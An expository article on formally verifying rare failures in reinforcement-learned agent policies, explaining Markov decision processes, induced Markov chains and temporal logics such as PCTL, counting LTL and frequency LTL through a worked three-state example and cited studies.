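# Formal verification of rare failures in learned agent policies

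## Policies, executions and rare failures

Formal verification uses proof or exhaustive computation on a mathematical model to determine whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Probabilistic verification covers systems that behave partly at random, and its requirements usually allow a small probability of failure, such as a collision on at most one trip in a million. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces some of the earliest work to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to verify that randomised algorithms were correct. Technical standards for safety-critical systems now set similar targets through "safety integrity levels", which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure.

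Learned agents are a newer subject for formal verification. Their behaviour comes from training, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. The result is usually a neural network, and people can learn very little from its weights about what it will do in a situation that arises once in a million runs. An agent can work for months without a visible fault and still have a rare failure that matters a great deal once thousands of copies are running.

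### The environment model and the policy

Checking such an agent over time requires an environment model, a formal description of how the world responds to the agent's actions. This is usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, including one starting state, and a set of actions, some of which may be unavailable in some states. For every state s and available action a, it gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′. Labels on the states record the facts that a requirement will mention, such as "goal" or "collision". "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as the fuel left or the number of jobs done.

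Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses Frozen Lake, a small standard case in which an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes. The agent moves in the direction it intends with probability 0.33 and otherwise slips to one side or the other. The best possible policy for this grid reaches the goal with probability 0.822. The remaining failure probability of about 18% comes from slipping, and training cannot remove it. An MDP often also includes a reward function, which is necessary for training but not for verification.

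A policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The simplest kind depends only on the current state and always picks the same action in that state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, defines policies more broadly, as rules that may depend on the whole history.

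Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and every state has a single distribution over next states. The result is the induced Markov chain. For a policy π that picks one action per state, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′). Many agents see only part of the state. *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper on maintenance policies for a network of bridges, handles this by giving the policy an observation O(s), so that the probability becomes P(s, π(O(s)), s′). Where the policy itself picks at random, one averages over its choices, as in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025):

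P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The chain combines the randomness of the world and the agent, and its reachable part omits what the policy would do in states it never visits.

### A three-state chain

Consider an induced chain with three states, "normal", "strained" and "bad", which starts in "normal" and moves with these probabilities:

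| From | To normal | To strained | To bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |
| strained | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 |
| bad | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers already include the effect of the policy's choices. The 0.001 in the second row could come from a policy whose one chosen action goes wrong by chance one time in a thousand, or from a policy that picks a ruinous action one time in a thousand and a harmless one otherwise. The averaging formula gives the same chain for both.

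Starting from "normal", the chain reaches "bad" in two steps with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Over a long run, it spends about a thousand steps in "strained" and one in "bad" for every million in "normal", so the share of bad steps is 1 in 1,001,001. On average, 999 of every thousand visits to "strained" end harmlessly, so even someone who watches the near misses will mostly see the system recover.

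### Bad events and bad executions

An execution is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the policy in its environment. A bad event is a single step or state that breaks a stated requirement. In the three-state chain, any visit to "bad" is a bad event. A bad execution is one that, taken as a whole, violates the property.

Whether an execution is bad depends on the property being checked, not just on whether the execution contains a bad event. Under the property "never enter bad", one bad event makes the whole execution bad, however many thousands of good steps surround it, and a second changes nothing. Under a property that tolerates two bad events per execution, an execution with one is acceptable. An execution can also be bad although no single step in it is. For example, a taxi that circles forever without finishing its job violates the requirement to finish. Often the property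 combines several conditions. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, count a simulated landing as safe only if the position, vertical speed, pitch, horizontal speed and contact of both legs all lie within set tolerances at touchdown, so a landing that is on target but too fast is a bad execution.

A check of the agent's behaviour over time therefore takes three inputs: the environment model, the policy and the property. Temporal logics express the property exactly; an example in words is "the probability of ever reaching a collision is at most 0.01". The result holds only for that combination, and it applies to the real world only as far as the environment model matches it. Gross tested six small networks that steer a taxi, with weights written by language models, and all six completed two jobs with probability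 1. When he moved the same networks to an environment model with a third job, four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0. Those two went wrong in states that come after the second job, when the two-job property was already satisfied, so checking that property could not detect the failures.

### Why rewards and ordinary tests reveal so little

Training raises a policy's average reward. Suppose the three-state chain earns one point for every step outside "bad" and loses 1,000 points for every step in it. Its average is about 0.999 points per step. A policy that never fails but does two per cent less useful work would average 0.98, so training would favour the one that fails. Jiang and Yang note that, of two policies, the one with the higher expected reward can have the lower probability of a safe outcome. A large enough penalty would make training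 favour the safe policy, but a learner that enters "bad" once in a million steps gets very little information about what led to it.

Longer training does not by itself prevent failures. In a simplified two-dimensional landing simulation, Jiang and Yang froze copies of a controller at intervals during training and tested each on up to 100 fresh landings, with a target of 95% safe landings. They used fresh landings because results from training runs can overstate safety. The test of the copy from 7 million training steps was still inconclusive after 100 landings, while their procedure rejected the copies from 8 and 9 million steps after 30 and 31 landings.

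Tests of that size are too small to measure a failure rate of one in a million. Jiang and Yang note that ten safe landings out of ten and 200 out of 200 both give a success rate of 100%, though the longer series is much stronger evidence. Even a controller that fails once in a thousand landings has about a 90% chance of completing a hundred without a failure.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) measured how often a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand would fall. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more episodes than training did for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. When they compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. They estimated that if one accident outweighed 100 million miles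 of good driving, a self-driving car would need a test drive of at least 100 million miles. The humanoid is a small agent by 2026 standards, but the number of random tests needed depends on the failure rate, and a one-in-a-million failure is about nine times rarer than the humanoid's fall.

Scoring a policy by its individual decisions can also be misleading. One of the taxi networks in Gross's experiments chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but had probability 0 of meeting its safety requirement, which was to complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. Two other networks chose optimally in only 39% of the states and still completed their jobs with probability 1, because the states they got wrong did not affect the outcome.

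Testers can also use falsification, which searches for disturbances that make a system fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers falsification, along with methods for finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification is good at exposing bugs. However, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search that finds no failures provides no guarantees.

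### Checking a finished policy

Formal methods can also be used earlier, while the policy is being learned. Manganaris and colleagues divide the robotics literature into policy learning, where a specification guides training, and policy verification, which checks whether an existing policy meets a specification. Kwiatkowska and colleagues see a clear recent trend towards building "correct-by-construction" controllers from a specification, mainly using MDPs.

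A model checker can compute the lowest and highest probabilities of failure that any policy could produce in the MDP. If the highest is below the limit, every policy passes, including the learned one. If the lowest is above the limit, as it would be for a 5% limit on failures in Frozen Lake, retraining is pointless because no policy can pass. If the limit falls between the two, the model checker has to analyze the Markov chain induced by the actual network to determine whether the learned policy passes.

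A verdict on one network also does not carry over to a changed version. The taxi network with 98.4% accuracy originally had an accuracy of 37.9%, and at that point it met its safety requirement with probability 1. A round of repairs, meant to bring its choices closer to the optimal ones, raised the accuracy but made the network violate the requirement. One further repair, which used the model checker's result as feedback, made it meet the requirement again. Safer training methods can make a good policy more likely, but someone still has to check the final network and recheck it after each edit. If the network is frozen, anyone can repeat the check and get the same result.

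### One decision or a whole execution

Methods for checking trained policies differ a good deal in how much of an execution they cover. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies them by paradigm (formal or probabilistic), strength of guarantee and temporal scope. Of these, temporal scope matters most for rare failures.

Step-wise verification examines a single decision. It determines whether any input in a given set makes the network produce a forbidden output. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the network must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a small margin of the nominal one. This method needs no environment model, so ordinary neural-network verifiers can be used. Multi-step verification analyzes the policy together with its environment and determines whether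 an execution can reach an unsafe state. Step-wise tools are far more mature. The survey's comparison table lists more than a dozen of them and three multi-step entries, and multi-step methods still lack standard benchmarks.

Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety because errors compound. In the three-state chain, no single step from "normal" reaches "bad", so examining the policy's decisions in "normal" may well find nothing wrong. Examining them in "strained" might reveal a ruinous action, but not how rarely the agent enters that state. A limit of one failure per million executions depends on both the agent and its environment, so a method that leaves out the environment cannot confirm it. Marzari and colleagues list low-probability events over long horizons as an open problem, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly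 overstate them.

### Exact values, bounds and estimates

Even with all three inputs, different methods of obtaining a probability give different assurances. Exact computation solves equations over the reachable states of the induced chain and returns the true probability for the model, up to a small numerical error. A sound bound is provably on the safe side of the model's true probability, but may be far from it. A statistical estimate is calculated from sampled executions and has a stated confidence, typically given as an interval from a procedure that captures the true value in, say, 95% of repetitions.

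Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, report that most tools for the basic problems either run a numerical algorithm on a complete representation of the state space in memory or sample behaviours at random, and some combine the two. Memory is the obvious limit on exact computation, while sampling is limited by the rarity of the event. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes it as unfeasible to draw enough ordinary samples for a tight interval around a rare event's probability. On the three-state chain, an exact computation gives the long-run share of bad steps as 1 in 1,001,001. A sound bound might be "at most 1 in 500,000", and an estimate might be "between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 600,000, with 95% confidence".

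## Writing down a limit on bad executions

A requirement such as "the agent must almost never enter a bad state" doesn't specify which quantity has to be small. It could be the probability that an execution contains any bad event, the number of bad events in one execution, or the share of an execution's steps that are bad. It could also be the number of different executions that contain a bad event, however likely each one is. A policy can keep one of these quantities small while another is large.

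The table gives all four for the three-state chain, where the moves from "normal" to "strained" and from "strained" to "bad" each have probability 0.001.

| Quantity | Case | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a bad execution | at least one bad event within 1,000 steps | about 0.001 |
| Number of bad events in one execution | three or more within a million steps | probability about 0.08 |
| Frequency within one execution | share of bad steps in an endless execution | about 9.99 × 10⁻⁷ |
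| Number of distinct bad executions | four steps, starting from "normal" | 5 of 13 |

In 1,000 steps there are about a thousand places where the one-in-a-million pair of moves into "bad" can start, which gives 0.001. Over a million steps the expected number of bad events is λ = 0.999. Bad events in this chain are rare and almost independent of each other, so their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of that kind. The probability of three or more is then

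1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 0.08

The frequency is the long-run share, 1 in 1,001,001. The last row comes from listing the possible four-step executions. With n, s and b standing for the three states, the five bad executions are n-s-b-n-n, n-s-b-n-s, n-n-s-b-n, n-n-n-s-b and n-s-n-s-b. They make up 38% of the possible executions, but their combined probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

### Conditions on a single execution

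Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what must hold along one execution over time. Its formulas combine state labels with "not", "or" and two temporal operators, "next" (X) and "until" (U). Forejt and Krčál (2015), in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, give the grammar as

φ ::= α | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where α is any label. To read a formula, take an execution ω and write ω(i) for what remains of it after the first i steps. The rules are then:

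- α holds on ω if the first state of ω has the label α.
- X φ holds on ω if φ holds on ω(1), that is, from the next step onwards.
- φ U ψ holds on ω if there is some k such that ψ holds on ω(k), and φ holds on ω(j) for every j smaller than k.

Two abbreviations cover most safety requirements. F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, and G φ ("always") is short for ¬F ¬φ. "Never enter bad" becomes G ¬bad. The safety requirement on Gross's taxi is an "until" formula:

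¬(passenger ∧ low_fuel) U both_jobs_done

An execution violates the formula if the taxi runs low with a passenger on board or drives forever without finishing. Formulas can also nest temporal operators. *Property Specification*, a manual page for the model checker PRISM, gives the example F G (error ∧ ¬repair), which describes an error that is never repaired.

Two formulas can hold on the same executions in one model and on different executions in another. In the three-state chain, G (strained → X ¬bad) holds on the same executions as G ¬bad, because the only way into "bad" is through "strained". If a later version of the environment model had a direct route from "normal" to "bad", an execution that took it would violate G ¬bad but could still satisfy G (strained → X ¬bad).

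An LTL formula is either true or false of an execution, so LTL alone cannot express that almost all executions satisfy a formula. If every execution must satisfy G ¬bad, a policy that fails once in a million executions violates the requirement, as does one that fails every other time.

### Bounding a probability

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds the missing number. It has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of an execution:

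State formulas: φ ::= true | α | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P⋈p [ ψ ]

Path formulas: ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ

The symbol ⋈ stands for one of <, ≤, > and ≥. The formula P≤p [ ψ ] holds in a state if the executions that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at most p. The bounded until, φ₁ U≤k φ₂, requires φ₂ to hold within k steps and φ₁ to hold in every state before that. As in LTL, F≤k φ is short for true U≤k φ.

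A limit of one in a thousand on entering "bad" during the first 1,000 steps is therefore

P≤0.001 [ F≤1000 bad ]

The three-state chain narrowly satisfies this property, but would fail if the limit were 0.0005 instead of 0.001. Model checkers also accept the query P=? [ F≤1000 bad ], which returns the probability itself. This query is usually more useful because a result of "true" doesn't show the margin.

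Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, applied a formula of this kind to a learned policy. Their agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid, with a 20% chance at each step of moving at random, and the formula limits the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. An expert policy had a 24.6% probability of doing so. Zhou and Li trained a policy on 10,000 of the expert's demonstrations, none of which passed through an unsafe cell. The learned policy had an 82.6% probability of entering one, because nothing in the demonstrations distinguished unsafe cells from their neighbours. When they fed the model checker's counterexamples back into training, the probability fell to 19.0% with a limit of 20%, and to 4.2% with a limit of 5%. The choice of limit also affects which policies pass, since the expert meets a limit of 25% but not one of 20%.

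Because P⋈p [ ψ ] is itself a state formula, it can appear inside another one. In the three-state chain, P≥0.001 [ X bad ] is true only in "strained". The formula

P≤0.01 [ F≤10 P≥0.001 [ X bad ] ]

thus limits the probability of getting, within ten steps, into a state where the next step could go wrong with probability 0.001 or more. The true value is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.00996, and the formula holds. This is a way of limiting near misses without having to label the dangerous states by hand.

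PCTL does not allow one temporal operator directly inside another, so F G (error ∧ ¬repair) is not a PCTL path formula. PRISM also accepts LTL formulas inside the P operator, so a specification can bound the probability of any condition on an execution that LTL can express.

When an MDP's policy has not been fixed, PRISM checks whether P<0.01 [ F error ] holds under every possible policy. For "multi" queries, which combine several requirements, it checks by default whether at least one policy meets them all. A "true" result from a "multi" query is therefore no evidence that the trained policy meets them. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, where this difference doesn't arise because there is only one policy to check.

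### Expected counts and long-run averages

The P operator is about whether something happens. To express how much of it happens on average, model checkers let the user attach numbers to states or transitions. These numbers are usually called "rewards", even when they measure harm. If every "bad" state has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0, the total reward along an execution is the number of bad events in it, and the R operator bounds the expected value of that total.

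The operator has several forms, which differ in where the sum stops. R=? [ C≤k ] is the expected total reward over the first k steps. For the three-state chain and a million steps, it is 0.999. R=? [ F φ ] is the expected total until the execution first reaches a state where φ holds. With a reward of 1 for every step, R=? [ F bad ] is the expected time to the first bad event, which is 1,001,000 steps here. A steady-state form gives the long-run average per step, which Storm's manual page *Properties* writes as LRA. PRISM's S operator, as in S≤0.000001 [ bad ], bounds the long-run probability of being in a bad state, which for this chain is the same 9.99 × 10⁻⁷.

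PRISM sets the reward of F φ to infinity whenever the probability of reaching φ is below 1. A taxi policy that finishes in 20 steps in all but one in a million executions, and otherwise circles forever, therefore has an infinite expected finishing time, as does a policy that never finishes. For the first policy, one would want separate figures for the probability of finishing and the time taken by the executions that do finish.

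A limit on the expected number of bad events also limits their probability. By Markov's inequality, the probability of m or more bad events is at most the expected number divided by m. An expected count of at most 0.001 over 1,000 steps therefore guarantees that the probability of any bad event is at most 0.001. The bound gets looser for larger m. With an expected count of 0.999, the inequality allows up to a third of executions to have three or more bad events, while the chain's true figure is 8%. A low probability of any bad event does not guarantee a low expected count, which can still be very large if the few bad executions contain enough bad events.

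### Limits on the number of bad events

Some requirements are about the number of bad events in each execution, for instance "no more than two". Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010), in *Counting LTL*, extended LTL with constraints on how many states along an execution satisfy a given formula. Their later paper, *Counting CTL* (2012), does the same for a logic that can also quantify over executions ("on some execution", "on all executions"). The central operator is an "until" with a constraint C attached:

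φ U[C] ψ holds on ω if, for some i, ψ holds on ω(i), φ holds on ω(j) for every j < i, and the states numbered 0 to i − 1 satisfy C.

The constraint compares counts with numbers. In #bad ≥ 3, the term #bad is the number of those states in which "bad" holds. An execution with three or more bad events satisfies F[#bad ≥ 3] true. The counting logics have no probability operator, but a formula of Counting LTL still picks out a set of executions, so one can put it inside P:

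P≤0.1 [ F[#bad ≥ 3 ∧ #true ≤ 1000000] true ]

Since "true" holds in every state, #true counts the states visited so far. The formula limits the probability of three or more bad events among the first million states to 0.1. The three-state chain satisfies it because that probability is about 0.08.

The constraint covers only the states before position i, so a bad event at position i does not yet count. This can easily cause an off-by-one error in a formula. Laroussinie and colleagues avoid this error in an example where a cash machine may lock a PIN only after at least three wrong attempts. They forbid any execution that reaches "lock" with two or fewer errors before it.

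Plain LTL can also count, in a clumsy way. "At least three bad events" is

F (bad ∧ X F (bad ∧ X F bad))

A limit of 1,000 would need a thousand nested copies in the ordinary formula, but only one number in the counting version. Laroussinie and colleagues found that several of their counting logics, which extend the branching-time logic CTL, can express nothing that CTL can't, but that even the shortest translations into CTL are often exponentially longer. With subtraction, the counting logics can also express properties that no fixed limit can. For example, the constraint 100 · #error − #true < 0 holds when fewer than one per cent of the states so far are errors, however long the execution is.

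#### Putting the counter in the model

In practice the easier route is usually to leave the logic alone and change the model. Add a counter c to the state, starting at 0 and stopping at 3. Whenever the original chain moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, s′), the new chain moves with the same probability

from (s, c) to (s′, c′), where c′ = min(c + 1, 3) if s′ is bad, and c′ = c otherwise.

"Three or more bad events within a million steps" has now become a question of reaching a state, which ordinary PCTL can express:

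P≤0.1 [ F≤1000000 c = 3 ]

The three-state chain grows to 11 reachable states. One of the first examples in PRISM's manual page has the same form. It requires the probability of more than five errors within 100 time units to be below 0.1, and the model stores the number of errors as a variable.

The counter must record events without influencing them. PRISM's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a small "checker" module for this purpose, which moves from 0 to 1 when a chosen action occurs. The module makes the model somewhat larger but leaves the timing and probabilities of everything else unchanged. With a learned policy, the network must also keep receiving its old observation, without c, because adding the number of failures left to its input would make it a different policy.

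Laroussinie and colleagues have two reservations about this alternative. It requires changing the model under verification, which may be inconvenient or impossible, and it becomes awkward when the thing to be counted is a temporal formula and not a label. One of their examples counts the states from which an alarm could follow at the next step, and a counter for those would depend on what the model can do next. The two approaches can also be combined, as in *Flat Model Checking for Counting LTL Using Quantifier-Free Presburger Arithmetic* (2019), where the models have integer counters and formulas can constrain both those counters and the number of times a label has occurred. For limits on plain bad events, however, the counter in the model is enough, and it works with standard tools.

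### Shares of an execution

A fixed count makes less sense for an agent that runs indefinitely, because any policy with a constant failure rate will eventually exceed it. A frequency property instead limits the share of bad steps. Several logics express such limits, which measure the share over different stretches of an execution.

Frequency LTL relaxes the "until" operator. Its inventors, Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2020), in *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"*, restate the definition while correcting a proof that no algorithm can decide for every formula whether some execution satisfies it:

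φ U≥r ψ holds on ω if, for some j, ψ holds on ω(j) and φ holds at no fewer than r · j of the j positions before it.

When r = 1, U≥r is the ordinary "until". With r = 0.999999, the formula ¬bad U≥r done requires the agent to finish with at most one bad step in a million along the way.

The position j need not be the first one at which ψ holds. Bollig and colleagues illustrate this with the formula a U≥1/2 b and the sequence c, b, a, a, b, b followed by endless c's. No position before the first b has an a. Two of the four positions before the second b do, which makes the formula true, even though the share drops to two fifths by the third b. This can create a loophole in a safety requirement. Suppose an agent takes one bad step and finishes at step ten, and "done" stays true from then on. After a million idle steps, the share of bad steps is small enough to meet the limit, so the execution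 passes. The formula enforces the limit at the moment the agent finishes only if "done" is true at that moment alone.

Forejt and Krčál look at the whole endless execution. Their operator G^p, "frequency globally", is a relaxed form of "always":

G^p φ holds on ω if lim inf (n → ∞) of (1/n) · |{ i < n : φ holds on ω(i) }| is at least p.

The fraction is the share of the first n positions from which φ holds. This share may keep fluctuating as n grows, and the limit inferior is the lowest level to which it keeps returning. *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU* (Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský, 2015) includes a second version with the limit superior, the highest such level. The limit inferior is the cautious choice for the share of good steps. Negation swaps the two limits, so rewriting "enough good steps" as "not too many bad steps" requires swapping them too.

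The share of good steps in the three-state chain is 0.999999001, so G^0.999999 ¬bad holds with probability 1 and G^0.9999995 ¬bad holds with probability 0. No threshold gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because Forejt and Krčál prove that if executions end up in the same inescapable, fully connected group of states, either almost all of them satisfy a given frequency formula or almost all violate it. The three-state chain consists of one such group.

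In a chain with several groups, however, the average failure rate can meet a limit that some executions far exceed. Suppose a policy soon settles into one of two modes. With probability 0.999 it never fails again, and with probability 0.001 it fails on one step in every thousand from then on. The expected long-run share of bad steps is one in a million, so S≤0.000001 [ bad ] is true, even though one execution in a thousand has a failure rate a thousand times the limit. The formula P≥0.9999 [ G^0.999999 ¬bad ] is false for this policy because only 99.9% of executions keep to the limit.

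Events that become rare enough also have no effect on frequencies over an endless execution. If an agent fails at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it fails infinitely often, but only 20 times in the first million steps. The share of failures tends to zero, so even G^1 ¬bad holds. A finite chain cannot produce this pattern with positive probability, because any state it visits infinitely often has a positive share of the steps. It can still fail many times before it reaches the set of states where it stays, and those failures don't affect whether G^1 ¬bad holds either.

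Another problem is that the denominator includes steps where the requirement doesn't apply. Forejt and Krčál give the example of a network service that should answer each query at the next step, which they write as G^0.95 (query → X response). A step without a query counts as a success because the implication is automatically true. The rarer queries are, the larger the share of them that can go unanswered. If queries arrive on half of the steps, the service can leave one in ten unanswered and still satisfy the formula.

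Probabilistic Frequency Temporal Logic (PFTL) avoids this with a conditional frequency. Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki (2011), in *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking*, define an operator Q with an interval I of steps, a limit q and two formulas. Over a finite interval,

The formula Q^I≤q ⟨ψ₁ | ψ₂⟩ holds on ω if, among the indices i ∈ I for which ψ₂ holds on ω(i), the fraction for which ψ₁ also holds is at most q. In symbols, the condition is |{ i ∈ I : ψ₁ and ψ₂ hold on ω(i) }| ÷ |{ i ∈ I : ψ₂ holds on ω(i) }| ≤ q.

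For an unbounded interval, the conditional frequency is defined using limits, much as in Forejt and Krčál's work. The service requirement becomes an upper bound on ⟨¬X response | query⟩, the share of queries that get no response on the next step. In the three-state chain, the long-run frequency ⟨X bad | strained⟩ is 0.001, a thousand times the overall frequency of bad steps, because it counts only the steps on which something could go wrong. If the condition ψ₂ never holds in the interval, the formula is true by definition, so an agent that receives no queries satisfies the requirement.

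The Q operator can go inside P, so one formula can set separate limits on executions and on the steps within each execution. In "With probability at least 0.99, at most 0.2% of the first 1,000 steps are bad", the 0.99 applies to executions and the 0.2% to steps. Tomita and colleagues introduced their logic because PCTL cannot directly express such a statement, and the steady-state and reward operators bound only expected values. Over a fixed number of steps, though, a limit on frequency is equivalent to a limit on a count. At most 0.2% of 1,000 steps means at most two bad steps, so the counter in the model is enough.

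### A fixed number of outputs

Sometimes the useful question comes up halfway through a run: given what has happened so far, can the execution still meet its limit? Antonelli, Buda and colleagues (2026), in *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events*, designed a logic for this, LTLFS. It extends LTL on finite executions with operators that compare the outputs so far with a target distribution for the complete series. The simplest of them measures the share up to the present. In a series of n outputs, after the m-th,

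□≥q φ holds if |{ l ≤ m : φ holds at output l }| ÷ m ≥ q.

A second operator, ⊙≥q φ, divides the same count by n, the length of the complete series. The result is the share that φ is certain to reach by the end, whatever the remaining outputs are. A third, ■≥q φ, is true if φ makes up at least a share q of the outputs up to this point in at least one series that meets the target. The operator ▷≥q φ is true if φ comes next in at least a share q of the series that meet the target and agree with the outputs so far. The last operator, ★≥q φ, depends only on the target, and for a single outcome it is true if the target share is at least q.

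Their example is an image generator that gets six requests for a picture of an engineer. Each picture independently shows a man with probability 0.75 and a woman with probability 0.25, and the target is three of each. Before the first picture, the chance of meeting the target is 20 × 0.75³ × 0.25³, or about 13%, since there are 20 ways to order three men and three women.

Suppose the first four pictures show a man, a woman, a woman and a man. The share of men is one half, so □≥1/2 man holds. Two men out of six are certain, which makes ⊙≥1/3 man true. To meet the target, the last two pictures must show one man and one woman, in either order, and the probability of that is

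0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

or 37.5%. For a generator that produced men and women equally often it would be 50%. Given that the series does meet the target, the fifth picture is equally likely to show a man or a woman, and ▷≥1/2 woman is true. This is a statement about the successful series only. The generator still produces a woman with probability 0.25.

Other beginnings make the target harder to reach. After three men in a row, the next three pictures must all be women, which has a probability of 1 in 64. If the first four pictures are all men, the target is already impossible with two pictures left. An imbalance partway through is not in itself a failure, because the first four pictures of a successful series can include one, two or three men.

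The ⊙ operator is probably the most useful part of the logic for rare failures. Suppose an execution of 1,000 steps may contain at most two bad steps. If one of the first 100 steps is bad, the share so far is 1%, five times the limit of 0.2%, but the execution can still pass. After a third bad step, ⊙≥0.003 bad becomes true and stays true however the policy behaves afterwards. The target distribution suits this case less well, because Antonelli and colleagues define it as an exact share for each outcome, while a safety limit sets only a maximum.

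### Counting executions or weighing them

Counting outcomes gives the correct probability when all of them are equally likely. Antonelli and colleagues use the example of four tosses of a fair coin, where six of the 16 possible sequences have exactly two heads, so the probability of two heads is 6/16. The executions of a learned policy are almost never equally likely, so counting the bad ones usually doesn't give the probability of a bad execution.

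A logic that counts executions does exist, for a different purpose. Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah (2019), in *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties*, study requirements on a whole set of executions, which computer scientists call hyperproperties. They start from HyperLTL, a version of LTL with variables that stand for entire executions, and add a counting quantifier:

∀π₁ … ∀πₖ. φ → (#σ : A. ψ ≤ n)

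The variables π₁ to πₖ and σ stand for executions, and A is a set of labels. The formula is true if, for every choice of π₁ to πₖ that satisfies φ, at most n executions σ satisfy ψ and differ from one another in the labels in A. Other comparisons can replace ≤.

Their main application is limiting how much a program leaks about a secret. A password checker has to reveal something, if only that a guess was wrong. If executions with the same visible input produce at most 2^c different visible outputs, an observer can tell apart at most 2^c possibilities, and so learns at most c bits about the password.

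Without a cutoff, the three-state chain would have infinitely many bad executions, so to apply the quantifier, the model has to stop after four steps, in an end state that repeats forever. The requirement is #σ : A. F bad(σ) ≤ 5, which needs no reference executions. If A includes all the labels, the count is five and the chain just meets the limit. If A includes only "bad", the count falls to three, because the bad event can happen at step two, three or four, and executions that differ only in their other labels count as one.

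None of this depends on the probabilities. If the chain moved from "normal" to "strained" with probability 0.5 instead of 0.001, five of the 13 executions would still be bad, but their combined probability would rise from about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to about 0.0011. The gap between the proportion of executions that are bad and their combined probability is even larger for longer executions. Fewer than one in 10⁵⁰ of the possible 1,000-step executions avoid "bad", but together they have 99.9% of the probability.

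The fraction of possible executions that are bad is therefore poor evidence for or against a policy's safety. A limit on how often an agent fails has to weight each execution by its probability, as the P operator does. Counting executions is appropriate when the size of the set is itself the concern, as with information leaks, or when the executions are equally likely.

### Choosing a formula

The choice of what to limit should depend on how bad events add up to harm. If a single bad event is a disaster, such as a collision, the requirement should limit the probability that an execution contains one, P≤p [ F≤k bad ]. It should state the number of steps k as well as p, since the same policy can pass for 1,000 steps and fail for a million. If each bad event does about the same harm and the harms add up, as with lost requests across a large fleet, it is sensible to limit the expected count.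 If one or two bad events are tolerable but more are not, the requirement should limit the probability of exceeding the tolerated number, using a counter in the model. For an agent that runs indefinitely and should work well nearly all the time, the natural choice is to limit the frequency of bad events. This limit should go inside a P operator so that it applies to individual executions, and if the agent acts only on request, the frequency should be measured per request.

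The most common mistake is probably to limit an average when the worry is a cluster of failures. Compare the three-state chain with a policy that behaves perfectly in 999 of every thousand executions of a million steps, and in the remaining one fails 999 times. Both have an expected count of 0.999, so no limit on the expected count over a million steps can separate them. The chain has at least one failure in 63% of such executions but practically never reaches ten. The other policy has failures in only 0.1% of executions, and all of those are catastrophic. A limit on the probability of any failure would favour the second policy. To rule it out, one needs a limit on large counts, such as

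P≤0.000001 [ F≤1000000 c ≥ 100 ]

Even a limit on the number of failures can be inadequate if timing matters. Three failures spread over a million steps may be harmless if an operator has time to recover after each one, but three within 1,000 steps leave too little time. In the three-state chain, the probability of three or more failures in a million steps is 0.08, but the probability that three of them fall within some stretch of 1,000 steps is only about one in two million. A simple counter cannot distinguish these cases, so the model has to store how long ago each of the last two failures happened, up to 1,000 steps back, which multiplies the number of states by roughly half a million.

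## Choosing the horizon

The formula P≤0.001 [ F≤1000 bad ] covers the first 1,000 steps of an execution and nothing after them. A policy that is certain to fail at step 1,001, perhaps because a battery runs out, can satisfy it as easily as one that never fails. For the three-state chain, the horizon changes the answer completely:

| Steps | Probability of at least one bad event | Expected number of bad events |
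|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10 million | 0.99995 | 10 |
| unlimited | 1 | infinite |

The long-run share of bad steps, about one in a million, does not depend on the horizon.

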